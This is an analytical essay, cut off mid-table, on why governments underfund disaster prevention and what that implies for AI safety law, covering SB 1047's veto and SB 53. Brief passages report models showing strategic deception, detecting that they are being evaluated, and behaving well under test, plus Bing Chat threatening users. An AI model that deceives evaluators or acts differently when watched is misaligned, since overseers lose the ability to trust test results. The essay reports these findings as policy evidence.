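Most versions of this claim go back to Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), which compared federal disaster spending in 3,141 US counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. It excluded Alaska, which doesn't report results by county. Relief spending consisted mostly of payments to people who had already lost something, such as farmers whose crops had failed. Prevention spending, which the paper calls preparedness, included flood control, beach erosion protection, and earthquake planning.

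For each county, they added up both kinds of spending over the three years before an election and estimated how the vote for the president's party changed with each. They allowed for disaster damage, the party's previous result in the county, lasting differences between counties, and anything that affected the whole country in a given year. In effect, they checked whether the president's party did better than usual in a county after the county received more money.

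Relief spending did bring votes. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. A separate calculation from national totals estimated that a small increase in relief spending bought one extra vote for about every $27,000. Prevention spending had no effect distinguishable from zero. The best estimate was slightly negative, and the margin of error includes a small loss of votes but no gain close to the one from relief.

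Federal spending fits these incentives. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on prevention. For every dollar of relief, it spent 28 cents on prevention before the 1988 election and 5 cents before the 2004 one. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told Healy and Malhotra that this was partly because critics of the response to the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew had focused on failures to help victims.

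The neglected spending would have saved far more than it cost. By their estimate, a 1% increase in prevention spending over two election cycles cut damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the extra 1% saved about $49 million and cost about $6.7 million, or $7.37 saved for each dollar. Prevention such as a levee keeps reducing damage after the next election, so they added the later savings, discounted by 4% a year for interest and 6% for wear, and arrived at about $15 per dollar. This is an average, and the next project would probably save less, because governments tend to build the most urgent ones first. Other estimates are lower, though even $4 per dollar would make prevention good value. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) cites $13 from the US Chamber of Commerce, and 2035 Initiative's *Voters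 care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* gives a range of $4 to $15.

The lack of a reward from voters is hard to interpret because the programmes were so small. Apart from firefighting grants that were mostly a response to terrorism, spending on prevention never exceeded $1.59 per person over the three years before an election. Many voters had probably never heard of the programmes, so the election results may be a poor guide to what they think of prevention.

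### Five possible reasons

Healy and Malhotra listed five mechanisms that might explain why prevention earned nothing, and they had data to check four.

| Possible reason | Pattern to expect if it is right | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Voters prefer money in their own pocket to shared benefits | Payments to individuals earn more votes | True of relief: payments to individuals earned votes and collective relief, such as clearing debris, did not. Only 0.4% of prevention went to individuals, too little to judge |
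| Voters don't notice prevention, partly because the news ignores it | Big projects earn votes even if small ones don't | Big projects earned nothing either, but there was no measure of news coverage |
| The benefits arrive under a later president, who gets the credit | Projects that start and finish within one term earn votes | They earned nothing |
| Voters are shortsighted | Spending in the year before an election counts for more | It counted about as much as spending over three years |
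| Voters can't see what would have happened without prevention | Voters reward prevention once they learn what it averted | Not tested |

The preference for individual payments is the best-supported explanation, but its support is only partial. One of the two researchers later wrote, in a summary of the study for the political science site Good Authority, that they had no direct evidence for why voters behave this way.

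The untested mechanism, that voters cannot see the harm prevention averted, matters most for hypothetical dangers. A family that receives a cheque after a flood knows roughly how they would have managed without it, but when a levee holds, nobody knows which houses would otherwise have flooded.

### A bill and no flood

Suppose a town has a 5% chance of a serious flood each year. The chance of no such flood in a four-year term is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so at least one strikes in about 18.5% of terms. The mayor spends $20 million on a levee that would cut the damage from a flood from $1 billion to $500 million. Counting at most one flood per term, the levee saves an average of about $93 million before the next election, more than four times its price.

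In about 81% of terms, though, no flood comes, and she faces the voters having spent $20 million with no visible result. A mayor who built nothing would also have had no flood damage, and would have had $20 million to spend on something else. If a flood does come, voters see $500 million of damage and have to rely on an engineer's estimate that another $500 million was prevented. Over 40 years the chance of at least one flood rises to about 87%, but she will probably have left office by then.

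The official does have one selfish reason to build, which is to avoid being voted out after a disaster. In the formal model of this choice in *To Act or not to Act?* (2020), she loses the next election if disaster strikes, but voters may also turn on her if they later judge her precautions wasteful. In the town, she risks losing office over a disaster in 18.5% of terms if she builds nothing, and risks being judged wasteful in the other 81% if she builds. Real voters may be more forgiving of disasters than the model assumes. Healy and Malhotra found no significant loss for the president's party from damage itself, and *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (2025) reports that mayors gained from disasters that struck shortly before an election, while disasters earlier in the term had no detectable effect.

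A FEMA programme called Project Impact had this problem. In the late 1990s it gave communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters together with local businesses. The Bush administration cancelled it in February 2001, on the same day that an earthquake hit the Seattle area. People credited the programme with limiting the damage.

*Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann 2023) came closer to testing whether officials lose votes because voters can't see the results of prevention. It describes an experiment in southern Malawi, which floods almost every year. Interviewers told people that a flood had occurred and asked them to choose between two invented candidates for parliament. The descriptions varied at random in whether each candidate had attempted prevention or relief, and in whether the attempt had worked.

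Respondents supported effort at relief more than effort at prevention. But when they learned that prevention had reduced the damage, they valued it about as much as effective relief. They seem to have assumed that prevention usually fails unless told otherwise. Each person made six such choices, and those who repeatedly saw prevention succeed showed some sign of becoming more willing to reward it. This supports the explanation that Healy and Malhotra could not test, though findings from rural Malawi may not apply to American presidential elections.

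### Why careful voters might distrust prevention

Healy and Malhotra's title calls voters myopic, but Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, use a mathematical model of elections to show that voters could behave the same way without being foolish. The result depends on who has what information.

Voters in the model see how much an official spends on prevention, whether a disaster happens, and how much relief follows. Only the official knows how likely the disaster was beforehand and whether he is corrupt. A corrupt official profits from prevention spending, for example through kickbacks from a contractor, so he wants to spend whether or not the danger is real.

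As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that 20% of officials are corrupt and that a town needs a dam 30% of the time.

1. Honest officials build a dam only when the town needs one, and corrupt officials always build. Dams therefore go up in 44% of cases: 24% from honest officials (30% of 80%) and 20% from corrupt ones.
2. A voter who sees a dam should now put the chance that the official is corrupt at 20 out of 44, or about 45%. An unknown challenger is corrupt with a chance of 20%. The sensible vote is for the challenger.
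3. An honest official can work this out too. If she wants to stay in office, she doesn't build, even when she knows that the town needs a dam.
4. Once honest officials stop building, a dam is a sure sign of corruption. Most corrupt officials stop as well, because they would rather keep the job than take one kickback and lose it.
5. Hardly anyone builds, and voters know that the town sometimes goes without a dam it needs. They re-elect the official anyway. A challenger would face the same suspicion and behave the same way, and an official who has not built anything looks, if anything, slightly more honest than a stranger.

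In Gailmard and Patty's model, then, voters are certain that officials spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish any who spent more. Educating voters about the value of dams wouldn't help, because they already know it but can't tell a necessary dam from one built for corrupt reasons.

Some experimental evidence supports the suspicion. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes a game in which leaders told citizens how much they needed to contribute to prevent a disaster, and the leaders could exaggerate the amount. When leaders gained personally from excess contributions, citizens trusted them less and contributed less to prevention.

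Other evidence suggests corruption is not the main obstacle. Hartmann told respondents how corrupt each candidate was, and they still expected less from prevention than from relief. The federal election results also show voters ignoring prevention rather than clearly punishing it. The model may fit the United States less well than a country where officials routinely steal from construction budgets.

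### What voters want when someone asks them

Election results can't show whether voters dislike prevention or haven't heard about it. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) therefore asked people directly, surveying 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, they explained the difference between prevention and relief, then asked about spending on each, warning that it might mean higher taxes. When they then asked which the government should put first, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Clear majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

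Support for prevention seems to reflect more than the proverb about an ounce of prevention, although some respondents repeated it in their written answers. When asked for their thoughts on disaster spending, before the survey had distinguished prevention from relief, 30% of respondents brought up prevention and 33% brought up relief. Support for prevention also remained high among people who read opposing arguments. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with putting prevention first averaged 0.80 among people who had read only the reasons for it and 0.72 among people who had also read the reasons for relief. The corresponding figures for putting relief first were 0.61 and 0.55.

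Gilens and colleagues also described a governor running for re-election who had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on disasters, or refused to. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief. The presidential elections showed the reverse.

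To see whether people vote the way they answer surveys, one study examined state ballot measures that dealt only with preventing natural disasters. Legislatures put 11 of these before voters at general elections between 1990 and 2022, and 82% passed, compared with 75% of all such referendums over a similar period. With only 11 cases, one more defeat would have put prevention slightly below the average. The comparison shows that prevention is about as popular as other measures legislatures send to the ballot, and some of these votes came soon after a disaster.

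Both studies discuss Proposition 1E, a bond issue of about $4 billion for flood control that 64% of California voters approved in 2006. Gilens and colleagues use it as evidence that surveys predict real votes, because a poll two weeks earlier had found about 60% in favour among people who had made up their minds. Healy and Malhotra note that experts had called the levees a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. Both points seem right. Californians were willing to pay for prevention, but it took a disaster in another state to get the measure on the ballot.

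They also describe how quickly concern faded in New Orleans. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there ranked flood protection as their top concern. Part of the drop is probably due to the second question allowing only one answer, but that is unlikely to explain all of it.

The surveys and the presidential elections conflict less than they seem to. Survey respondents learned about the imaginary governor's prevention spending from the survey itself, whereas most presidential voters had no idea what FEMA had spent in their county. Gilens and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion to cases where voters can see both kinds of spending equally well. The governor also had no record on anything else. In a real campaign, disaster spending competes with prices, crime and party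 loyalty, so a preference that decides the imaginary election may have little effect. Polls on AI show the same gap between supporting a policy and basing a vote on it.

The premise is therefore partly right. In ordinary conditions, officials seem to gain less from prevention than from relief, but the usual explanation, that voters don't want prevention, is probably wrong.

### The same 48%

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked Americans to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparing. Bechtel and Mannino interpret this as weak support, since it is significantly below half and prevention is much better value. Gilens and colleagues interpret the same figure as strong support, since it far exceeds what the government spends.

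The comparison with actual spending is more useful for judging whether voters are the obstacle. The federal government spends an estimated two to thirty times as much on relief as on prevention, depending on the years and on what counts as prevention. That puts prevention's share of the combined spending between roughly 3% and 33%. The median respondent favored a larger share for prevention than any of these estimates implies.

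In the same study, some respondents first read that more investment in preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. On average they gave about $5 million more to prevention than people who had not read this. More patient respondents were also more supportive of prevention, but people who had lived through disasters were no more supportive than people who hadn't, whether Bechtel and Mannino relied on respondents' own accounts or on county records of damage and injuries. This is evidence against expecting a disaster to convert the public to prevention, although living through a flood may affect people differently from watching a catastrophe on national television.

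### Legislators who misjudge their voters

Officials may underestimate how much voters want prevention. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed state legislators and the public. The public was equally interested in prevention and relief. Gilens and colleagues report that, after learning what their state spent, respondents on average wanted about six times as much spent on each. Legislators believed that voters cared more about relief, and said that they were less responsive to attentive voters on prevention than on relief.

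This kind of mistake can perpetuate itself. An official who thinks nobody cares about prevention doesn't advertise it, so voters don't hear about it or reward it, and the next official draws the same conclusion from the election results. Nicholas Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, tells officials to be bolder. He argues in the Georgia Tech article that voters are unlikely to punish officials for prevention spending if it isn't wasteful, has support from both parties, and officials explain the suffering it would avert.

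Those conditions are hard to meet, and misjudgement is only one possible explanation. Gilens and colleagues also suggest that the news covers damage more than precautions, that flood victims lobby harder than people who might be flooded, and that agencies sometimes fail at prevention even when politicians want it. Some governments do prepare. Bussell (2025) argues in *Shocks and Politics* that they do so when leaders have a motive and the state is capable, and that past exposure to hazards can give leaders that motive.

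### From floods to AI

Successful prevention is probably even harder for voters to see with AI than with floods. After a storm, engineers can measure how high the river rose against the levee and estimate what would have happened without it. If governments restrict the training of very capable models and no catastrophe follows, no comparable measurement will show whether the restrictions prevented one or there was never any danger. Floods also recur, so voters can learn over the years that levees work, much as Hartmann's respondents began to do over six rounds. Voters could learn this way from fraud and cyberattacks, which are frequent, but not from a permanent loss of control over AI.

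The methods that raised support for disaster prevention are also harder to use for AI risk. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found that information about past losses could increase support, and Bechtel and Mannino could cite Hurricane Katrina. Nobody can give voters figures for losses from a past AI catastrophe, or tell them that a dollar spent on AI safety saves fifteen. However, the finding that disaster victims were no keener on prevention than anyone else suggests that a lack of personal experience may not be the main obstacle. A lack of evidence that the precautions work could be a bigger one.

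After a flood, relief competes with prevention for money and political credit. Relief would be impossible after human extinction, because nobody would be left to receive it or to vote. But officials are still tempted to rely on relief for lesser dangers. A government that expects AI to destroy jobs can wait and then pay the unemployed, which would probably win more votes than a scheme that had quietly kept them employed.

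AI rules also differ from levees in who pays. The imaginary governor had to raise taxes, whereas a legislator can make developers test their models without raising taxes, which should make AI rules easier to sell to voters. But a levee costs each taxpayer a little, while AI rules could cost a few companies a great deal, and those companies can afford lobbyists. Gilens and colleagues suspect that officials listen most to small, vocal groups. If they are right, officials may hear most from companies that, unlike flood victims, want the government to do nothing. A halt to training would also cost customers and investors money, so the lack of a new tax would matter less.

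Gailmard and Patty's problem takes a different form with AI. Few officials could pocket money from a testing requirement, but voters know even less about how likely an AI catastrophe is than about how likely a flood is, and much of what officials know comes from AI companies. When a company warns about its own product, voters may suspect that it is advertising how powerful the product is, or that it wants rules smaller rivals can't afford. If people treat these warnings as citizens in the contribution game treated leaders who gained from exaggerating, they will discount them even when they are true. Evaluations by people with nothing to gain from the result would help, because voters would have less reason to suspect exaggeration.

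Party politics could also make disaster prevention a poor guide to AI policy. In *Experts and the politics of disaster prevention*, a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, Tali Mendelberg says that experts can still influence opinion on disaster prevention because it is not very polarised. On climate change, she says, people who doubt the science resent scientists who campaign. By 2026, worry about AI ending humanity had begun to divide American liberals from conservatives. If that continues, climate policy will be a better guide to AI policy than disaster prevention is.

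It is less clear whether legislators misjudge their voters on AI as they do on disasters. Congressional aides told Punchbowl News that AI would not be among voters' main concerns, which roughly matched the polls. They could still underestimate how many people would approve of an AI rule if they heard about it.

Prevention that people can see is the most promising exception. Healy and Malhotra note that the United States invested heavily in airport security, which every passenger sees, after the September 11 attacks. They also found that the Democrats, who held the presidency, gained 1.9 points more between 1996 and 2000 in Project Impact counties than elsewhere, though other differences between the counties could explain this. Rules that make AI developers publish their test results might work similarly, because an official could point to each dangerous ability that testing found before release.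 But officials may then choose precautions for how they look. Healy and Malhotra suspect that this happened with airport security, where spending may have been excessive.

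## How much evidence lawmakers ask for before they act

A legislator may back an AI safety rule because she thinks it is needed, even if it wins her no votes. Opponents will then ask for her evidence, which will always be incomplete for a danger that has not happened. A California bill and its successor show how much evidence lawmakers there asked for.

### Why evidence about AI comes slowly

AI changes faster than anyone can collect and assess evidence about its effects, which creates an evidence dilemma for lawmakers. If they act early, they may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but if they wait, they may act too late. Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma mainly to gaps in scientific understanding and to companies' control of information.

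Researchers often can't explain why a model produced a given answer, and tests before release poorly predict how models will behave afterwards. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. These models still scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests.

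Companies also keep much of what they know private, including what data they used, which safety problems came up during development, and how a model did in internal tests. Some have models in-house that are more capable than the ones they sell. Repeating their work would cost an outsider hundreds of millions of dollars.

Other obstacles would remain even if the evidence were good. Much of the damage from AI falls on people who neither make it nor buy it, so companies gain too little from reducing it. A company that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful rival. Major legislation usually takes years, while the best systems improve from month to month. Some laws, for example, cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found they can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers,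 which such a threshold doesn't count.

Waiting helps with only some of these problems. Scientific understanding may well improve within a few years without any new law, but a company's unpublished test results will probably still be unpublished in five years unless somebody makes the company release them.

### What the critics of SB 1047 asked for

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, outlined his AI bill in September 2023 and introduced it as SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reports that, according to Wiener's office, these models would be substantially more powerful than any AI then in existence.

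The harms in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) were also hypothetical. The bill defines "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The definition also covers damage on that scale by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime, and other harms of similar severity.

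On August 7, 2024, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, objected to the bill in a letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models caused mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation, which she thought the bill largely ignored. She also objected that developers had no standardised tests to determine with confidence whether a model could cause critical harm, although the bill's liability rules depended on such tests.

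In the *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from the industry group NetChoice, opponents called the harms "entirely theoretical" because there were no real-world examples of anyone misusing such models to cause mass casualties. They were asking for the fifth degree of demonstration, serious harm that has already occurred, which would still be missing the day before the first such attack.

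Four days after Lofgren's letter, Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, citing forecasts and the companies' own admissions. OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified help with weapons of mass destruction as a potential threat from their models, and Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expected that models would soon be able to create new pathogens. On the missing standards, Wiener argued that a legislature that waited for them to become completely clear would never legislate. Other supporters, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), called the bill the "bare minimum" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, since no company would need a licence.

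Lofgren's point about tests is better than NetChoice's point about casualties, because it holds even if the danger is real. A company could pass an unreliable test and release a dangerous model, believing it had complied with the law. Wiener answered that the bill referred to industry practice and federal guidance, which would improve over time. But that doesn't settle what a developer should conclude from a poor test in the first year.

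Before the final votes, Wiener accepted amendments, several of them suggested by Anthropic, that limited the state to suing a developer only after harm had occurred or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. Both houses then passed the bill, so a majority of California's legislators were willing to impose duties meant to prevent a catastrophe before one had happened.

### A veto that asked for evidence and warned against waiting

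Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. But he wanted regulation to rest on evidence and science, including an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. This standard is lower than NetChoice's because measured trends and a forecast could meet it even if nobody had died.

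Newsom also objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, when smaller, specialised ones might prove equally dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. His worry about small models was itself a forecast about a danger nobody had seen. He didn't want to hold back innovation, and pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. These points took up much of his message, so the demand for evidence was one reason among several, and the message doesn't show how much that demand mattered.

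In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis. He also complained that Newsom called the risks urgent while asking the state to move with caution. Newsom's position is less inconsistent than Wiener made it sound, because anyone who takes both sides of the evidence dilemma seriously will want to act soon but worry about acting badly. Still, Newsom's message left legislators to guess what evidence would satisfy him.

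### What the governor's experts counted as evidence

Newsom asked three academics to advise the state: Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, so Newsom had not chosen the group to vindicate the bill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), published that June, does not endorse or oppose any particular law, but it rejects the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. It also accepts historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing, in which researchers deliberately try to make a system fail.

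Bommasani and colleagues point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. The example shows that prediction can be good evidence, but it makes predictions about AI seem more reliable than they are. Physicists can calculate the energy of an explosion from a well-tested theory, and there is no comparable theory for predicting what a more capable model will do. Bommasani and colleagues themselves call the scientific foundations of modern AI immature, and report that experts disagree about whether some of the gravest risks are months or decades away.

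They also listed what had changed since the veto:

- OpenAI's model o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists in a test, and the company expected its models soon to be able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.
- Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.
- Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks.
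- Recent models from several companies had shown more signs of strategic deception in tests, and could often detect that someone was evaluating them.

This is roughly the analysis of trends that Newsom had asked for. Nearly all of it belongs to the third degree of demonstration, danger shown in a test, and much of it came from companies assessing their own products. The later laboratory trial, in which access to AI made no significant difference for novices, is a reason for caution about the virology score. Bommasani and colleagues were also cautious, describing the deception that researchers had found as benign so far. They recommended measures that would produce better evidence: published safety information, third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection, and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

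### What was left in SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dealt with the same kind of danger. It passed the Senate 29 to 8 and the Assembly 45 to 7, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says the law adopts key elements of the expert report.

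The table compares the bills' main duties, using the text of SB 1047 and the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The 72-hour deadline comes from AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan and carry it out | Yes, before training begins | Yes |
| Report safety incidents to the state | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes |
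| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Give the state risk information | The full safety plan on request, and statements of compliance | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for models used inside the company |
| Hire an independent auditor | Every year from 2026 | No |
| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No |
| Be able to shut a model down | Yes, while the developer controls it | No |
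| Check customers who rent enough computing power to train a covered model | Yes, for operators of large computing clusters | No |
| New state board for frontier models | Yes | No |

SB 53 leaves out the clearest piece of substantive regulation in SB 1047, the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Most of the rest of SB 1047 was already process regulation. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi points out that the safeguards the governor objected to mostly came down to having a policy, disclosing it and following it, and SB 53 keeps those core requirements.

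A demand for evidence could explain why the release ban disappeared, because lawmakers who are unsure whether models are dangerous have some reason not to forbid them. It can't explain the missing audits, since audits produce evidence and the governor's experts had recommended independent evaluation. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement too. The cost to companies, or their opposition, seems a more likely reason than doubt about the danger.

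SB 53 is a counterexample to the claim that lawmakers won't act on a danger until it has caused harm. But it doesn't show that better evidence persuaded them, because both the bill and the evidence changed between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53. The weaker duties in SB 53 probably mattered more than the new test results. If those results supported any change, they supported stricter rules than SB 1047's, but Newsom signed looser ones.

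### The case for regulating in order to find out

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a lack of evidence about AI can be a reason to regulate it. Its premise is that the existing evidence is a skewed sample, partly because companies hold so much of it. For example, in February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a chatbot that occasionally threatened its users. The company patched the problem but never published a report on the cause, and it had no public-relations incentive to do so.

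Evidence is also skewed towards what is easy to measure. Developers can train a model not to make openly hostile statements about an ethnic group, but subtler prejudices in how it describes people remain and are harder to detect. A technology can also build up a reassuring record before it fails. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before the launch that destroyed it, and Casper and colleagues say those successes led engineers to neglect warnings.

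The premise that the industry is opaque is well supported, and Bommasani and colleagues, who are otherwise more cautious, also accept it. But the information companies hold back is not necessarily alarming. Some of it will be trade secrets, and some may be reassuring.

Casper and colleagues' next premise is that a high standard of proof favours delay, which suits any industry that expects regulation. They recall how companies used scientific uncertainty to hold off rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action without reasonably positive evidence, alongside a very similar passage from Lofgren's side of the SB 1047 debate. They also point out that a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy didn't disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to AI companies. A general note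 about unlisted affiliations was later added to the article's website.

The historical comparison is the weakest part of the argument. A claim that was wrong about cigarettes may be right about another product, and someone with a financial interest can still be correct. In all four historical cases, the danger turned out to be real. To judge how often demanding proof does harm, we would also need to count false alarms, which Casper and colleagues don't do.

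How much evidence lawmakers require depends on who is judging it. Lofgren thought there was ample evidence of AI discrimination, but Jacob Helberg, a Stanford adviser quoted on the Trump administration's priorities, said the problem "really doesn't exist" because there wasn't massive evidence of it. Even a danger that already has victims can therefore fail to meet a strict enough standard of proof.

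Casper and colleagues' argument rests mainly on a distinction between substantive regulation, such as a ban on a food ingredient, and process regulation, such as a requirement to print nutrition facts. Not knowing whether an ingredient is harmful is some reason to put off banning it, but it is also a reason to require the label, which helps people find out. They accept that ignorance about AI can be a legitimate argument, though not necessarily a decisive one, for postponing substantive rules. They argue that the same ignorance is a reason not to postpone process rules.

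They propose fifteen measures of this kind, including registration of frontier models, risk assessments by the company and by outsiders, monitoring after release, and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine of the fifteen in full and five in part. The United States had only one at the national level, a government institute for AI safety.

They also explain why companies won't document dangers unless the law requires it. Lawyers advise clients against writing down a product's risks, because an opposing lawyer may later show the document to a jury. A careful company therefore exposes itself to lawsuits that a careless one avoids. If every developer had to keep such records, and courts could compare records across developers, staying ignorant would no longer be an advantage.

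It would be odd to ask for more evidence about AI and also oppose the rules that would supply it, even if everyone who asked did so in good faith. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the comparison with tobacco.

### Whether unreliable probabilities count against disclosure

Many people who want evidence-based AI policy accept much of this argument. Bommasani and colleagues recommend "evidence-generating policy" and say lawmakers should concentrate on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what search engines and other technology already pose. SB 1047 had moved in this direction by excluding harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The 2024 article reserved its high standard of proof for "highly committal" policy, which is close to what Casper and colleagues call substantive regulation.

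Lawmakers have good reason to be cautious about policies that commit them to a particular course. A ban can stop useful products as well as dangerous ones, and it may target the wrong danger. Bommasani and colleagues argue that early decisions about a technology tend to persist, and give the design of the internet as an example. They conclude that safety should be built in early, but the same persistence means an early mistake could last a long time.

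Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a more radical objection. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), which Casper and colleagues quote, they argue that no one can meaningfully estimate the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that there is no past data to calibrate a prediction. They conclude that policymakers should avoid committing themselves and should not act on speculative estimates.

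Nobody can check an estimated 10% chance of extinction the way they can check a weather forecaster's record. If the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about thirty of them. If one expert puts the chance of extinction at 10% and another at 0.1%, the choice between them could decide whether a government halts an industry. People who must obey that decision can reasonably ask for better evidence than one expert's intuition.

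This is a serious argument against resting a halt to training on a single number. But a probability that nobody can estimate might still be high, so the argument doesn't show that the danger is small. It is also much weaker against disclosure rules. To justify making companies publish their test results, a lawmaker only needs to believe that companies know important things that the public doesn't. The expert who says 10% and the one who says 0.1% should both want to know if a model has helped someone make a pathogen, and such reports are among the few things that might bring their estimates closer together.

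Narayanan appears to agree at least in part. He and sixteen others wrote the 2024 article. Casper and colleagues say it calls for a registry, evaluation, incident reporting and monitoring, but they criticize it for not specifying what regulators should do about any of these.

The objection still applies to what a disclosure law covers. SB 53 makes large developers report on catastrophic risk, but not on discrimination or lost jobs. Legislators had to judge that catastrophes were likely enough to be worth asking about, though they didn't need a precise figure. They also need some sense of how serious the danger is to decide how much paperwork is worth requiring.

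### What disclosure costs, and whom it favours

Casper and colleagues say process regulation burdens companies far less than substantive regulation does, because a company wrongly caught by a threshold just has some extra paperwork. This is probably right for the largest developers. ZwillGen, a law firm, gives SB 53's threshold as 10²⁶ calculations, and a company that can afford that much training can afford people to write reports. The fines for breaking the law, up to $1 million according to BillTrack50 (2025), are also small compared with training costs of hundreds of millions. A much lower threshold would burden small companies more, since a start-up with ten employees might need one of them just for compliance.

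Bad evidence may do more damage than paperwork. Lofgren's complaint about immature tests and Newsom's worry about a "false sense of security" apply equally to a law that makes companies publish test results. If a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, a published result could reassure people who ought to be worried. Outside evaluators could publish how they ran the test and how far to trust it, which is another reason to regret the loss of the audits.

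A law that holds companies to their own safety plans may also encourage vague plans, because a promise to consider appropriate measures is much harder to break than a promise to stop training when a test score passes a certain number. Bengio and colleagues found that the voluntary plans that existed before SB 53 already varied widely in scope and that most set no explicit numerical limit on risk. Letting courts compare companies' records, as Casper and colleagues suggest, would give developers some reason to be as specific as their most careful rival.

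Process regulation isn't neutral between more and less regulation. Critics fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded people, which is how a democracy should work. That is a good answer if the information is representative. But incident reports record failures and leave out ordinary successful use, so a product with a hundred incidents could be dangerous or just widely used. Regulators would also need usage figures to tell which.

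Disclosure requirements can also take the place of stricter rules. SB 53 prevents California's cities and counties from passing their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A legislator who voted for it can tell worried constituents that the state has addressed the risk, even if no one reads the reports it requires.

Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* interprets SB 53 as a first step that starts with transparency and builds the evidence for later regulation. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to say in detail how it and similar laws would affect companies' practices. For the plan to work, someone also has to decide what evidence would justify going further. An if-then commitment would settle that in advance, but SB 53 doesn't contain one. If a developer reported an alarming result, legislators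 would still have to argue about whether it was enough.

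## When acting before proof is worth its cost

A lawmaker who accepts that an AI danger might be real must choose between acting now and waiting for better evidence. Waiting does no harm if the danger turns out to be imaginary, but if it is real, the outcome depends heavily on whether a warning arrives in time to act on it. A small model illustrates this trade-off.

### A rule for acting or waiting

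Suppose a danger is real with probability p and would do damage D. A policy costing c would remove a share m of that damage. The government can adopt the policy now or only after a usable warning. If the danger is real, such a warning comes in time with probability q.

| Case | Probability | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
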